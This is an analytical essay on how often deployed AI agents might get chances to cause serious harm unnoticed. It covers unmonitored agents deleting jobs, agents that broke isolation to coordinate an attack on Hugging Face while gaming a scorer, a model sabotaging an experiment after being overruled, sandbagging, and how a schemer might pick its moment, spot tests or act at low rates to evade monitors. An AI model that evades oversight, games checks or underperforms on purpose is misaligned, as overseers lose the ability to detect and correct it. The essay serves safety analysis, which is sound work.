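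None of this is good evidence of scheming. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models kept describing the real systems as simulated. By September it placed more blame on the models, which it thought had reasoned about the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Both failings make an open connection more dangerous, but scheming would require the models to hide an aim from their overseers.

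### Unmonitored agents with sensitive access

The August risk report describes a lapse that fits the definition of an opportunity more closely. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The company was neither logging this employee's use of AI nor covering it with automated monitoring. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents that ran without the usual permission checks, and these were also unmonitored. One of them deleted many jobs that were running on the computers.

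Anthropic found out through the damage. As the rud.is commentary points out, monitoring had not exposed the agents. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

Wide access and missing monitoring were not independent here, because both came from the way one employee had set up one task. Multiplying their two small probabilities would therefore give a wrong estimate of how often they occur together. The combination would recur every time the employee used that set-up. The published accounts do not specify how long the set-up had existed or how many sessions ran under it, so the incident establishes that such sessions occur, but not how often.

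The lapse is also a poor basis for an estimate because it came to light through a conspicuous act, the deletion of many jobs. If an unmonitored agent had done its work properly, or had quietly done something harmful, Anthropic would have had nothing to investigate, so the number of known cases is a minimum. The deletion is also no evidence that the agent was scheming, and a schemer would have had good reason to avoid such an obvious act.

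Mowshowitz says that any given mistake this stupid won't be made, but that at least one of them definitely will be. This applies the argument from scale to human error, and it seems right, because a company has a great many tools, accounts and old instructions and only has to get one of them wrong.

Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. When it published the August report, its after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of its most sensitive computers. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended the monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

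### Eleven months without filters

The third lapse was much larger but gave the model much less it could exploit. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors held 133 million exchanges without the bioweapon filters. About 50,000 people, vetted by vendors rather than by Anthropic, had this access.

The cause was a single setting, intended for internal use, that switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged, so reviewers received nothing that looked wrong. If blocking and recording each fail once in 1,000 cases, they fail together once in a million cases when the failures are independent, but once in 1,000 when one setting controls both. A developer that multiplies the failure rates of its safeguards without checking what they have in common may greatly underestimate how often a session has no protection.

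The lapse is also a clear example of gaps clustering. While the setting was in place, every exchange through these platforms lacked the filters, and almost any check of the company's other traffic would have missed the problem. Anthropic did not consider the platforms as a source of risk in its first risk report, in February 2026, although the gap was still open. The company now thinks it is more likely to have similar problems that it does not know about.

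Few of these exchanges probably gave the model an opportunity to scheme. The filters were mainly meant to stop people from misusing it, and most of the conversations were short. The model could have given dangerous advice, but it could not have tampered with Anthropic's computers without access to them.

Anthropic later used a model to search what the contractors had written, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is decent evidence that few contractors were trying to build weapons, but it has little bearing on scheming because the search covered only the human side of the conversations.

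### From lapses to a rate

These cases can't be combined into an estimate of how often opportunities arise, because the figures measure different things. The 141,006 runs are those that Anthropic searched, the 133 million exchanges are those that lacked a particular filter, and the agents on the sensitive computers have no published total. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a broader collection. It lists 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping and deception. Without the number of sessions these incidents came from, nobody can calculate a rate from them either.

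A developer can estimate how often opportunities arise better than outsiders can, because it can count its powerful sessions and check how many had effective monitoring. It would have to keep counting, since both numbers are changing. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright twelve months earlier. It argues that better safeguards and training have steadily made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do keeps growing.

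Suppose the share of sessions with high permissions rises from 0.1% to 1%, and better monitoring cuts the unmonitored share of those sessions from 1% to 0.1%. The two changes cancel out, so one session in 100,000 still has high permissions and no monitoring. If the developer also runs ten times as many sessions, the number of such sessions rises from 100 to 1,000 a day.

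## Whether many instances are many independent chances

Instances of one model share their weights, so if training has given the model a hidden aim that persists in every context, every instance has it. The arithmetic so far, however, is based on each session being a separate chance for something to go wrong.

In an interview quoted in *The Case for Mixed Deployment*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research says that probably less than 1% of Google's employees are spies, whereas with instances of a single model there are probably "either none scheming against you or all scheming against you". Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, each of whom independently has a 1% chance of being a spy. It almost certainly employs around 100 spies. If it instead runs 10,000 instances of a model that has a 1% chance of being a schemer, there is a 99% chance that none of the instances are schemers and a 1% chance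 that all of them are.

### One draw for the whole model

Let π be the probability that the model is a schemer, and let q be the per-session rate if it is one. Assume for the moment that a model without hidden aims never does serious harm on purpose. The chance of at least one success in N sessions is then

π × (1 − (1 − q)^N)

The part after π is the basic formula for the probability of at least one success. A probability can't exceed 1, so the whole expression can't exceed π, however many sessions the developer runs.

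Suppose the probability that the model is a schemer (π) is 1%, a schemer's chance of success in each session (q) is one in a million, and the developer runs a billion sessions. A schemer would succeed about 1,000 times, so at least one success would be practically certain. The overall chance of at least one success is therefore 1%, the chance that the model is a schemer. Someone who treated the sessions as independent would multiply π by q to get an average rate of one success in 100 million sessions. They would then expect ten successes and put the chance of at least one at over 99.99%.

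| Sessions | Expected successes if the model is a schemer | Chance of at least one, with one shared disposition | Chance of at least one, treating sessions as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.63% | 1% |
| 100 million | 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1% | over 99.99% |

Over a billion sessions, both methods give an average of ten successes. With a shared disposition, that average comes from a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of about 1,000. For small harms that add up, such as petty thefts, the expected total is the same either way. For an irreversible harm that needs only one success, the chance of at least one success matters most, and it is 1% with a shared disposition but nearly 100% if the sessions are independent.

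This is a serious correction to the argument from scale, which concluded that a success somewhere was likely. But the rarity of opportunities still isn't reassuring. In a single session, the risk is the 1% chance that the model would scheme multiplied by the one in a million chance of an opportunity, or one in 100 million. Over a billion sessions, the risk is a million times higher, about 1%, and the rarity of opportunities no longer reduces it. Running the model less would hardly help, because the developer would have to cut the billion sessions to about 700,000 to halve the risk.

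The chance of producing a schemer also grows as a developer trains more models. If ten successive models each had an independent 1% chance of being a schemer, there would be nearly a 10% chance that at least one was. But successive models are not independent, so Anthropic treats the good record of its earlier models as evidence about later ones. It gave this evidence less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases. It also acknowledged that corrupted training data could substantially change alignment from one release to the next. Similarity between models lowers the total risk in this example, but it also means that one flaw in the training method could affect the whole series.

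### Coherent and context-dependent misalignment

Many instances of a model can fairly be treated as a single draw if the model has the same hidden aim nearly everywhere. In its April assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic called this *coherent misalignment*. The assistant is best described as one broadly consistent misaligned agent, and computations that people would consider misaligned influence most of its actions. Such an agent may still look normal in many situations because it can be careful.

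An assistant with context-dependent misalignment is better described as several agents that appear in different contexts, at least one of which is misaligned while the others may be genuinely safe. Anthropic places models on a spectrum from fully coherent to misbehaving only occasionally, on a single unique prompt. Its rough measure of coherence is the share of possible inputs on which perfect tools would reveal misaligned computations.

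The ceiling is likely to be much higher for context-dependent misalignment. Whether the weights contain a dangerous trigger is still one draw, but so many inputs could be triggers that the probability of at least one existing may be far higher than the probability that the whole model is a schemer. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of containing a trigger that leads to a successful harmful act in one session in a billion. The chance of at least one success is then about 32% over a billion sessions, compared with 1% for the possible schemer above, and close to the 50% ceiling over ten billion.

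The argument from scale therefore applies most directly to context-dependent misalignment, since more sessions mean more chances to encounter a rare trigger. Even these chances are not fully independent, because a trigger in instructions or files shared by all of a company's agents could appear in thousands of sessions at once.

Anthropic nonetheless considers coherent misalignment the more severe problem. A model that is misaligned nearly everywhere will also be misaligned when its best opportunities arrive. It can take many small harmful actions that add up, or do something minor in one session that makes a larger act possible later. It is also more likely to have learned to hide its misalignment, because training would have penalised any that showed. Misaligned behaviour that never appeared in training was never penalised, so the model might show it quite openly when it does appear.

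Coherent misalignment should be easier to find before release than a narrow trigger, because more inputs would reveal it. A model with a narrow trigger can pass testing because it behaves well on almost everything testers try. Qureshi, summarising research by Owain Evans, describes models that pass standard safety evaluations but keep contextual triggers that testers do not know to look for.

Anthropic encountered a related problem when it deliberately trained a model that would put flaws into code only after several sessions had used the same memory file. Its alignment audit did not detect this model, although its monitoring caught the harmful behaviour. No single fresh session could have revealed the problem, because the trigger depended on what earlier sessions had left in that file.

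By August, Anthropic had split its distinction into coherence and *pervasiveness*. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, coherence now meant whether the misalignment serves a consistent goal, and pervasiveness meant how broad a range of inputs brings it out. A model could therefore have a consistent hidden goal that only a few contexts activate. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August risk report, gives the resulting ratings. Anthropic thought unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely. It rated the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment as low, but with less confidence. If pervasive misalignment did exist, though, Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that something would prevent catastrophic harm.

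### When the opportunity is the trigger

Anthropic points out that a narrow set of triggers may not include the situations in which a misaligned model could do the most damage. For example, an odd phrase that brings out a hostile persona might appear mostly in chats where the instance has no access to anything important.

Anthropic conceded that a trigger and a good opportunity could coincide, and that there "may be some reason to expect correlation" between how good an opportunity looks and how inclined the model is to take it. Mowshowitz raised the extreme case, in which the opportunity is itself the trigger.

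A model of this kind would be honest in ordinary sessions and in any test that offered it nothing. It would act in the same sessions as a patient schemer and succeed as often, even though it acquires its aim on the spot and the schemer has had one all along. Shared weights matter again, because every instance with enough leverage would tend to respond in the same way. Over enough sessions, the risk approaches the probability that training has produced a model of this kind.

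Mowshowitz doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than pervasive misalignment, and suggests it might be more dangerous. He is right that merely calling misalignment context-dependent offers little reassurance, but his objection does not show how common models with this kind of misalignment are.

Redwood Research describes one way the link could arise without planning. An AI might consider ambitious strategies only once it is clearly working in the real world on an ambitious task. Such tasks often come with more computing power and wider permissions, so the tasks that prompt the AI to consider these strategies would often also give it more opportunity to carry them out. Redwood also argues that misaligned AIs with no good opportunity to spread their misalignment might not try, which would concentrate attempts where they could succeed. An AI whose goals extend only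 to its current task is an exception, because it cannot wait for a better moment and so might be more willing to risk getting caught.

### When instances communicate

The calculations above assume that each instance has to find and use an opportunity by itself. If instances can leave messages for one another, one instance's discovery can become available to all of them.

Suppose a harmful act requires three separate discoveries, and each instance has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of making each one. A single instance has a one-in-a-billion chance of making all three. Among 1,200 isolated instances, the chance that any of them makes all three is about one in 830,000. If the instances pool their findings, different instances can make different discoveries. The chance that at least one instance makes a given discovery is about 70%, so the chance that the group makes all three is about 34%,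 in which case every instance has all three.

Communication can therefore raise the success rate in every session connected to the channel, and a rate measured on isolated instances may be far too low. Some harms cannot be counted per session. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a 2025 espionage campaign in which hackers had Claude break the work into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents carried out. Humans directed that campaign, so it was not scheming, but someone checking one session at a time could have judged many of the sessions harmless.

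Agents are also likely to have more contact with each other. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents could plausibly interact with each other more than people do.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks with an automated scorer, and had meant to isolate them from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated anyway, on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which had contracted Greenblatt, of Redwood Research.

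The first message on the main board dates from the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 agents joined within a few hours. The attack began within three days, on 11 July. By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

Unintended faults in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and the agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The incident is therefore weak evidence about scheming, but strong evidence that instances can stop acting independently even when their developer expects them to be isolated.

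The agents' behaviour fell somewhere between a single draw and 1,200 independent ones. Most of the activity came from one internal OpenAI model and roughly 5% from another, GPT-5.6 Sol, so most participants probably had the same weights. By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then using the board were taking part in the attack. If each of the 1,200 had decided independently, with a 1% chance of joining, only about a dozen would have joined.

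However, the figures do not give a usable rate of willingness. Dividing 700 by 1,200 would understate it, because most of the other 500 seem not to have been using the board during the attack. Dividing by the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched would understate it even more, because most of those never joined the board.

The agents also had similar circumstances, since all or nearly all of those involved had started with ExploitGym tasks. In LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, readers noted an estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. Many instances therefore faced the same pressure to cheat at the same time, which would have made their behaviour more alike even without a message board.

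Some agents still made different choices. The same discussion describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided to avoid it, and another that had played a large part in the attack but vetoed a plan to manipulate people. Shared weights make instances' decisions similar but do not guarantee that they will be identical.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. One agent coordinated much of the work and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. An estimate of how one isolated instance would behave, or what it could do, would have missed most of this.

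### Whether somebody would notice a spreading plan

Three months before the incident, Anthropic had argued that a complicated plan was unlikely to spread widely among instances of Mythos Preview without somebody noticing. The instances could pass information to one another by changing code, sending internal messages or asking users to post things, but automated systems or employees monitor these text channels. Models also struggled to write complex ciphers that a monitor could not read. If a large piece of unusual information reached hundreds of instances over a few days, at least one person would probably see it.

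Anthropic also thought that the first attempt to spread a plan would probably go wrong. The message might fail to persuade enough other instances and still attract attention, or the misbehaviour it caused might be easy to spot. This argument is reasonable for a model that is not especially careful, but Anthropic itself says it applies mainly to attacks that take days and to damage that people can repair. A single irreversible act may be over before anybody reads the messages.

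The OpenAI incident is a hard case for this argument. Messages reached hundreds of instances over a few days, yet Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The agents went unnoticed without a sophisticated cipher, writing in heavily abbreviated but recognisable English. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has also described agents using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, a period the investigation did not cover.

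Still, Anthropic made its argument about deployments with safeguards like its own, so a failure at OpenAI does not refute it. Anthropic had also considered that models might discover an unmonitored channel, and judged the remaining risk low. After July, that judgement needs better support, because something very similar has happened at another leading developer. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, the incident made the company less confident in one of its arguments against pervasive misalignment.

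Reading the messages was difficult even after OpenAI knew about the attack. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and used roughly $400,000 of AI model credits. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they described as "often-unreliable". A developer that relies on somebody coming across a plan needs them to find it during ordinary work, without a known attack to prompt the search.

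Redwood Research largely accepted Anthropic's argument for Mythos Preview, because the model was not good enough at making long-term plans and carrying them out stealthily. Redwood expects that limitation to disappear soon. It also points out that misalignment could spread without a plan. It cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, as a case of a character trait spreading through the internet during deployment. The behavior was conspicuous, which supports Anthropic's expectation that people would notice, but the trait had already spread by the time they did.

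Preferences might also spread between instances through text that seems unrelated to them, which would be harder to detect. In research that Qureshi summarises, a model that had learned to prefer owls generated apparently meaningless sequences of numbers. Another model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, and the effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model. Redwood thinks something similar could conceivably happen when instances merely read each other's text, but calls this concern speculative. The owl experiment is not direct evidence for it, because the second model was trained on the numbers, which changed its weights.

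### Instances that expose the others

Running many instances also creates many potential informants. If 700 instances encounter a harmful plan and each has an independent 1% chance of telling a person about it, the chance that at least one does so is 99.9%. Like the argument that scale favors the schemer, this one depends on the instances acting independently. If they share a disposition to keep quiet, adding more of them does not make a report more likely.

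Context-dependent misalignment is the more favourable case, because most instances of the model would still be honest. Anthropic notes that agents that very rarely misbehave can help supervise other agents if their failures are independent. A trigger that spreads along with the plan would undermine that independence, since it could also affect the instances that would otherwise report it. An honest instance also has to warn someone, because staying out of an attack, as the OpenAI agent that decided to avoid the malicious activity did, does not alert anybody to it.

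The evidence on whether models report misbehaviour by copies of themselves or related models is mixed. Anthropic used Claude models extensively to grade and monitor Mythos Preview. Its researchers spent tens of hours checking transcripts by hand and found no sign of deliberate tampering with the scores. They also ran a few small tests in which a model acting as a monitor had a reason to overlook misbehaviour by another instance of itself. Anthropic saw nothing concerning, but acknowledged that the scenarios were probably not very realistic.

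The Hugging Face investigation was less reassuring. The investigators relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself been a minor participant. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion, they describe an AI analyst that failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. The investigators saw no straightforward lying and had no specific evidence that the understatement was intentional, but a monitor that understates misbehaviour is unreliable even if it does so unintentionally.

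One response is to use different models, so that they are less likely to scheme together. *The Case for Mixed Deployment* argues that a company that doesn't fully trust any of its models should often run a mixture. An honest model could expose the signals that schemers use to coordinate, point out hidden weaknesses in code, or save evidence before a schemer deletes it. Mixing helps if an honest minority can do more to prevent a catastrophe than a scheming minority can do to cause one.

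The post gives an example with ten types of AI, one of which is more trusted than the other nine. There is a 20% chance that all ten scheme and a 20% chance that none do. In the remaining 60%, the trusted type has a 10% chance of scheming and each of the others has a 20% chance, independently. If danger rises very steeply with the proportion of schemers, using only the trusted type gives a 26% chance of catastrophe, and the best mixture reduces this to about 20%. Mixing cannot reduce it below 20%, because it doesn't help when all ten types scheme.

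In the same example, mixing types increases the risk of harm that needs only one successful act. Suppose any scheming type would eventually cause a catastrophe if the company used it. Using only the trusted type still gives a 26% chance of catastrophe, but using all ten gives about 73%, because one scheming type among them is enough. The post favours mixing overall, but counts the theft of secrets, research sabotage and blackmail as the strongest considerations against it.

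A commenter on the post questions how much it helps to give a schemer fewer chances. In the commenter's example, a model has a 50% chance of being misaligned and, if misaligned, a 30% chance of copying its weights out of the company, so the overall risk is 15%. If the company instead splits the work evenly between an aligned model and a misaligned one, a misaligned model is certain to be deployed, but it has half as many chances. Even if those chances were independent, halving them would only cut the 30% to about 16%, slightly worse than 15%. The commenter suspects the real benefit is smaller, after hearing from two researchers that doubling the length of a deployment changes safety little if auditing grows in proportion.

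According to the same reply, having an aligned model monitor a misaligned one is more promising. A company could therefore let its most trusted model do the work and use different models only as checkers. This adds models that could report misbehavior without giving every model the permissions needed to act. An aligned checker has a chance to catch a misaligned working model, and a misaligned checker would probably struggle to do much harm if the working model is aligned.

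## Whether an instance can recognise a rare opportunity

In the worked example, an instance recognised one real opportunity in ten. The example left out the opposite mistake, seeing an opportunity where there is none. A schemer has to avoid this mistake too, because an attempt in the wrong session will probably fail and may reveal that the model is scheming. Avoiding it is hard when real opportunities are rare.

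### False alarms

Suppose again that one session in 100,000 contains a real opportunity, but now an instance recognises half of the real ones and wrongly sees an opportunity in 0.1% of other sessions. A day of 10 million sessions contains 100 real opportunities, and instances recognise 50 of them. The other sessions produce about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one apparent opportunity in 200 is real, even though the instances judge 99.9% of ordinary sessions correctly. Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease, because most positive results come from people who don't have it.

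If *f* is the false-alarm rate, and *o* and *r* are the chances of an opportunity and of recognising it, the share of apparent opportunities that are real is

(o × r) / (o × r + (1 − o) × f)

The false-alarm rate f has to fall to about o × r, which is 5 in a million, for an apparent opportunity to have even odds of being real. That is 200 times lower than 0.1%. For nine apparent opportunities in ten to be real, f has to fall to about one in 1.8 million. An instance could require stronger signs before counting a session as an opportunity, but it would then miss more of the real ones. If it recognised only one in ten real opportunities, even odds would require a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

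The task is easier than these figures suggest, because most sessions are easy to rule out. An instance that answers cooking questions can see that it has no access to anything important. Suppose that 10,000 sessions a day come with high permissions, that all 100 real opportunities are among them, and that the instance never mistakes a session without high permissions for an opportunity. It could then make 50 mistakes among the other 9,900 high-permission sessions and still have even odds. That is an error rate of about 0.5%, which is demanding but much less so than 5 in a million.

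An instance may have difficulty telling which sessions give it unusual power. It can often find out what permissions it has, but it may have no way of knowing whether a monitor will read its work or whether the company keeps a backup. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring had gaps that an AI with enough understanding of its situation could in principle predict. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the most important gaps, they did not mention these. Anthropic concluded that the gaps probably worked more like random blind spots than weaknesses the model could reliably exploit.

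This is useful evidence, although a schemer would have reason to hide a good guess. Anthropic also conceded that its monitoring relied significantly on obscurity. Someone who knew about the gaps in monitoring could reveal them to the model by corrupting its training data, though Anthropic thought this very unlikely.

Requiring even odds is also arbitrary. A model with a lot to lose from exposure might wait until it was 99% sure the opportunity was real, while one that expected its developer to replace it next month might act on a 1-in-200 chance. False alarms therefore restrain a patient schemer much more than a reckless one.

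### Tests that resemble opportunities

Developers deliberately add to the false alarms by running tests that look like a chance to misbehave unobserved, to see whether the model takes it. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 such tests a day alongside its 10 million ordinary sessions, and instances that cannot tell the tests from real opportunities see an opportunity in half of them. That adds 500 false opportunities a day. Even if instances never misjudge an ordinary session, only 50 of the 550 apparent opportunities, or one in 11, are real.

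The tests make up only 0.01% of the traffic, but they have a large effect because they copy the features that mark a real opportunity. A schemer gains little by requiring stronger signs before it acts if the tests show those signs too.

A model that recognises tests mistakes far fewer of them for real opportunities. If it correctly dismisses 99% of tests and sees an opportunity in half of the rest, the 500 false opportunities fall to five.

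| Sessions the instance mistakes for opportunities | Real opportunities recognised in a day | False ones | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of ordinary sessions | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 5 in a million ordinary sessions | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Half of 1,000 tests, but no ordinary sessions | 50 | 500 | 9% |
| Five of 1,000 tests, but no ordinary sessions | 50 | 5 | 91% |

However, recognising tests does not reduce false alarms in ordinary work, because a model may be certain that a session is real and still not know whether anybody is watching.

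### Choosing a moment

Anthropic had no test designed to measure whether Mythos Preview could judge when to attempt a harmful task, so it adapted SHADE-Arena and a second test, Minimal-LinuxBench. The second test also pairs an ordinary task with a harmful side task, but it more closely resembles Anthropic's own use of the model. In the adapted versions, the model was supposed to skip any side task it did not expect to complete unnoticed. A model with good judgement should attempt fewer side tasks and succeed at a larger share of those it attempts.

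In SHADE-Arena, Mythos Preview attempted only one of the side tasks and succeeded unnoticed in about 35% of its attempts, well above its usual rate. In Minimal-LinuxBench it also made fewer attempts, but a smaller share of them succeeded. Anthropic thought the SHADE-Arena result might be a coincidence, or that chances of success might be easier to judge there. One task is too few to distinguish good judgement from luck, and the Minimal-LinuxBench result is evidence against good judgement. Anthropic concluded that these tests provided "some evidence" that the model could not reliably assess good opportunities for covert action.

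### Acting rarely

A model that cannot tell which sessions are safe could instead act at random, but very rarely. If it acts in one session in a million, testers who run 5,000 sessions have about a 0.5% chance of seeing it act, but it would act about 1,000 times in a billion sessions after release.

This would help a model get through testing, but it isn't a substitute for recognising opportunities. If the 1,000 acts are spread at random, probably none would fall in the rare sessions that contain an opportunity. They would achieve little and leave the developer a lot of evidence. Acting at random is more useful for harms that are possible in almost any session, such as small flaws in code, than for harms that depend on a rare lapse in security.

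In *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026), Serrano and colleagues tested whether models can keep to a low rate of action. They gave models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Qwen-3 families repeated chances to take an easily detected action and asked them to take it with a set probability, in some cases as low as one in 10,000. The models were "surprisingly good" at this when they had an outside source of randomness. Without one, some could still keep to a low rate, but many acted too often and some stopped acting. Larger and newer models generally did better, so the researchers warned that safety arguments that rely on models being unable to do this may weaken.

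Anthropic's results were more reassuring. In its April assessment, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could take a harmless action at a chosen rate when they had obvious help, but Mythos Preview was worse at it. In more realistic conditions, every model Anthropic tested stopped taking the action entirely, even when the inputs varied naturally between runs. The test was also easier than real sabotage in one respect, because the models could reason openly about whether to act, while a schemer would have to hide that reasoning from a monitor.

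Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that a repeat of the test in June showed the same pattern. The models were supposed to act 1% of the time, and Anthropic ran each condition 4,000 times, so a model that kept to the rate would have acted about 40 times in each. In the harder conditions, no model acted.

Both sets of results show that models do much better with help than without it, but they are less consistent on the trend. Serrano and colleagues found improvement with newer models, whereas Anthropic found that Mythos Preview did worse than its predecessors and that Mythos 5 did not clearly outperform earlier models. There is decent evidence that these models would struggle to keep to a low rate by themselves, but it would be unwise to assume that their successors will too.

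### Whether the tests measured the model's best effort

Anthropic described several limits to its April evidence. None of the tests matched the judgements a model would have to make to steal its own weights, for example, or undermine safety research. Some may also have been unrealistically hard, because Anthropic put the secret the model had to keep into its instructions. A model with a hidden aim of its own would have no such secret in its context to reveal.

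The most awkward limit of these tests is that a model might *sandbag*, or deliberately perform below its ability. A schemer would have a reason to do so, because it would benefit if its developer believed it was bad at choosing its moments. Anthropic could not rule this out but considered it unlikely, because scores on the tests with harmful side tasks had risen plausibly from one generation of models to the next, and it doubted that Mythos Preview could fake a score that fitted the trend.

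The test of acting rarely did not fit this pattern, since the more capable model did worse. Anthropic called that surprising. After reading many of the transcripts, it found a more innocent explanation than sandbagging. The models tended to second-guess themselves whenever their own procedure favoured acting. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes returned to their original procedure anyway, but Mythos Preview did so much less often. In a separate test of research ability, however, Anthropic found one transcript in which Mythos Preview deliberately submitted a worse result to look less suspicious. Anthropic remained "moderately confident" that sandbagging had not undermined its evidence, but less confident than it had been for earlier models.

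A low score can also understate a model's ability without any sandbagging. Mythos 5's success rate in SHADE-Arena was at first near zero when the monitor could read its reasoning, but it rose to 9.2% after Anthropic tried harder to draw out the ability. In a different test, the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 better than both Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 at completing harmful side tasks undetected. Anthropic's own tests had not shown such an advantage over Mythos Preview.

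In August, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, partly because they were bad at acting selectively. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic worried that it might be wrong about this and accepted that many of its other claims would then fail. Mowshowitz thinks the conclusion is probably true for now but is sceptical of the evidence, since a model with strong covert abilities might also recognise the tests.

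### Whether models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often the model mentions a test in its reasoning or answers, but this misses unstated awareness. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor. But other analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

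Anthropic therefore also examines the models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of its findings on Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The later Claude Opus 4.8 put this suspicion into words more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, although Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that another measure showed the opposite and that Anthropic thought that measure was wrong. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such awareness significantly more than prior models.

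In an example from the Mythos 5 system card, the model came across a prescription for a blood thinner at ten times the normal dose, which a machine was about to dispense with no pharmacist on duty. In its reasoning, the model called the situation "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the "correct" behaviour for the test would be.

Anthropic measured Mythos 5's awareness of being tested in three ways. Two used the model's internal activity, and for the third, Anthropic asked it afterwards how likely the scenario was to be a test. All three measures showed high awareness but agreed only weakly. Awareness was lowest in scenarios built from real coding sessions, though even these did not look entirely like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* similarly builds tests from representative conversations and reports that this helps with evaluation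 awareness.

Recognising a real opportunity is harder than recognising today's tests, however. Anthropic found that more suspicious scenarios produced more evaluation awareness on every measure, and suggested that some real high-stakes situations might be strange enough to make the model suspect a test. It could not check this, because it had no reliable source of real sessions with comparably high stakes. A cautious schemer that suspected a test would hold back even when the opportunity was real. If real opportunities look mundane, such as a routine job on a computer that somebody forgot to monitor, a model might tell them from dramatic tests quite easily, but it would still have to tell them from other routine jobs.

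It is also unclear how much models change their behaviour when they suspect a test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse, but its levels of deception and power-seeking changed little. In Claude Opus 4.7, the same kind of intervention raised deception more than it had in earlier models.

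In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found a model that did not hold back when it suspected a test. They simulated an AI company in which an agent had objected to an experiment and the project's leader had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It voiced suspicion of a test in 12 runs and sabotaged seven of them, compared with four of the other eight. Twenty runs are too few to detect a modest difference, and the researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures. Still, a patient schemer would have held back when it suspected a test. Ten of the other models showed no covert sabotage in 200 runs, which could mean that they were not inclined to sabotage the work or that they were better at holding back.

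### Harm as a by-product

An agent doesn't need to recognise an opportunity if it does harm in the course of an assigned task. Suppose it is trying to finish a difficult job and a restriction gets in the way. It may go around the restriction without considering whether anybody is watching or whether this is the best moment to act. False alarms don't restrain such an agent, because it isn't waiting for anything. (The same is true of context-dependent misalignment if an odd input is enough to set it off.)

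In the worked example, instances acted in one in 1,000 of the sessions that contained an opportunity. An agent that never looked for opportunities but took a harmful shortcut in one in 1,000 of those sessions would produce the same per-session rate if its acts succeeded as often.

The evidence for this kind of harm is better than the evidence for scheming. The models that broke into real organisations during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were working on their assigned exercises, and in some cases they tried to stop the task. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm and attacked anyway. Its mistaken belief that it was in a simulation therefore cannot fully explain the attack.

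Similar behaviour occurred in ordinary work. During internal use of Mythos 5, Anthropic detected at least one "multiagent turf war", in which agents sharing resources used aggressive tactics against one another while trying to solve their assigned maths problems. Its analysis of the model's internal activity also indicated that Mythos 5 was aware, while acting recklessly, that its actions were transgressive.

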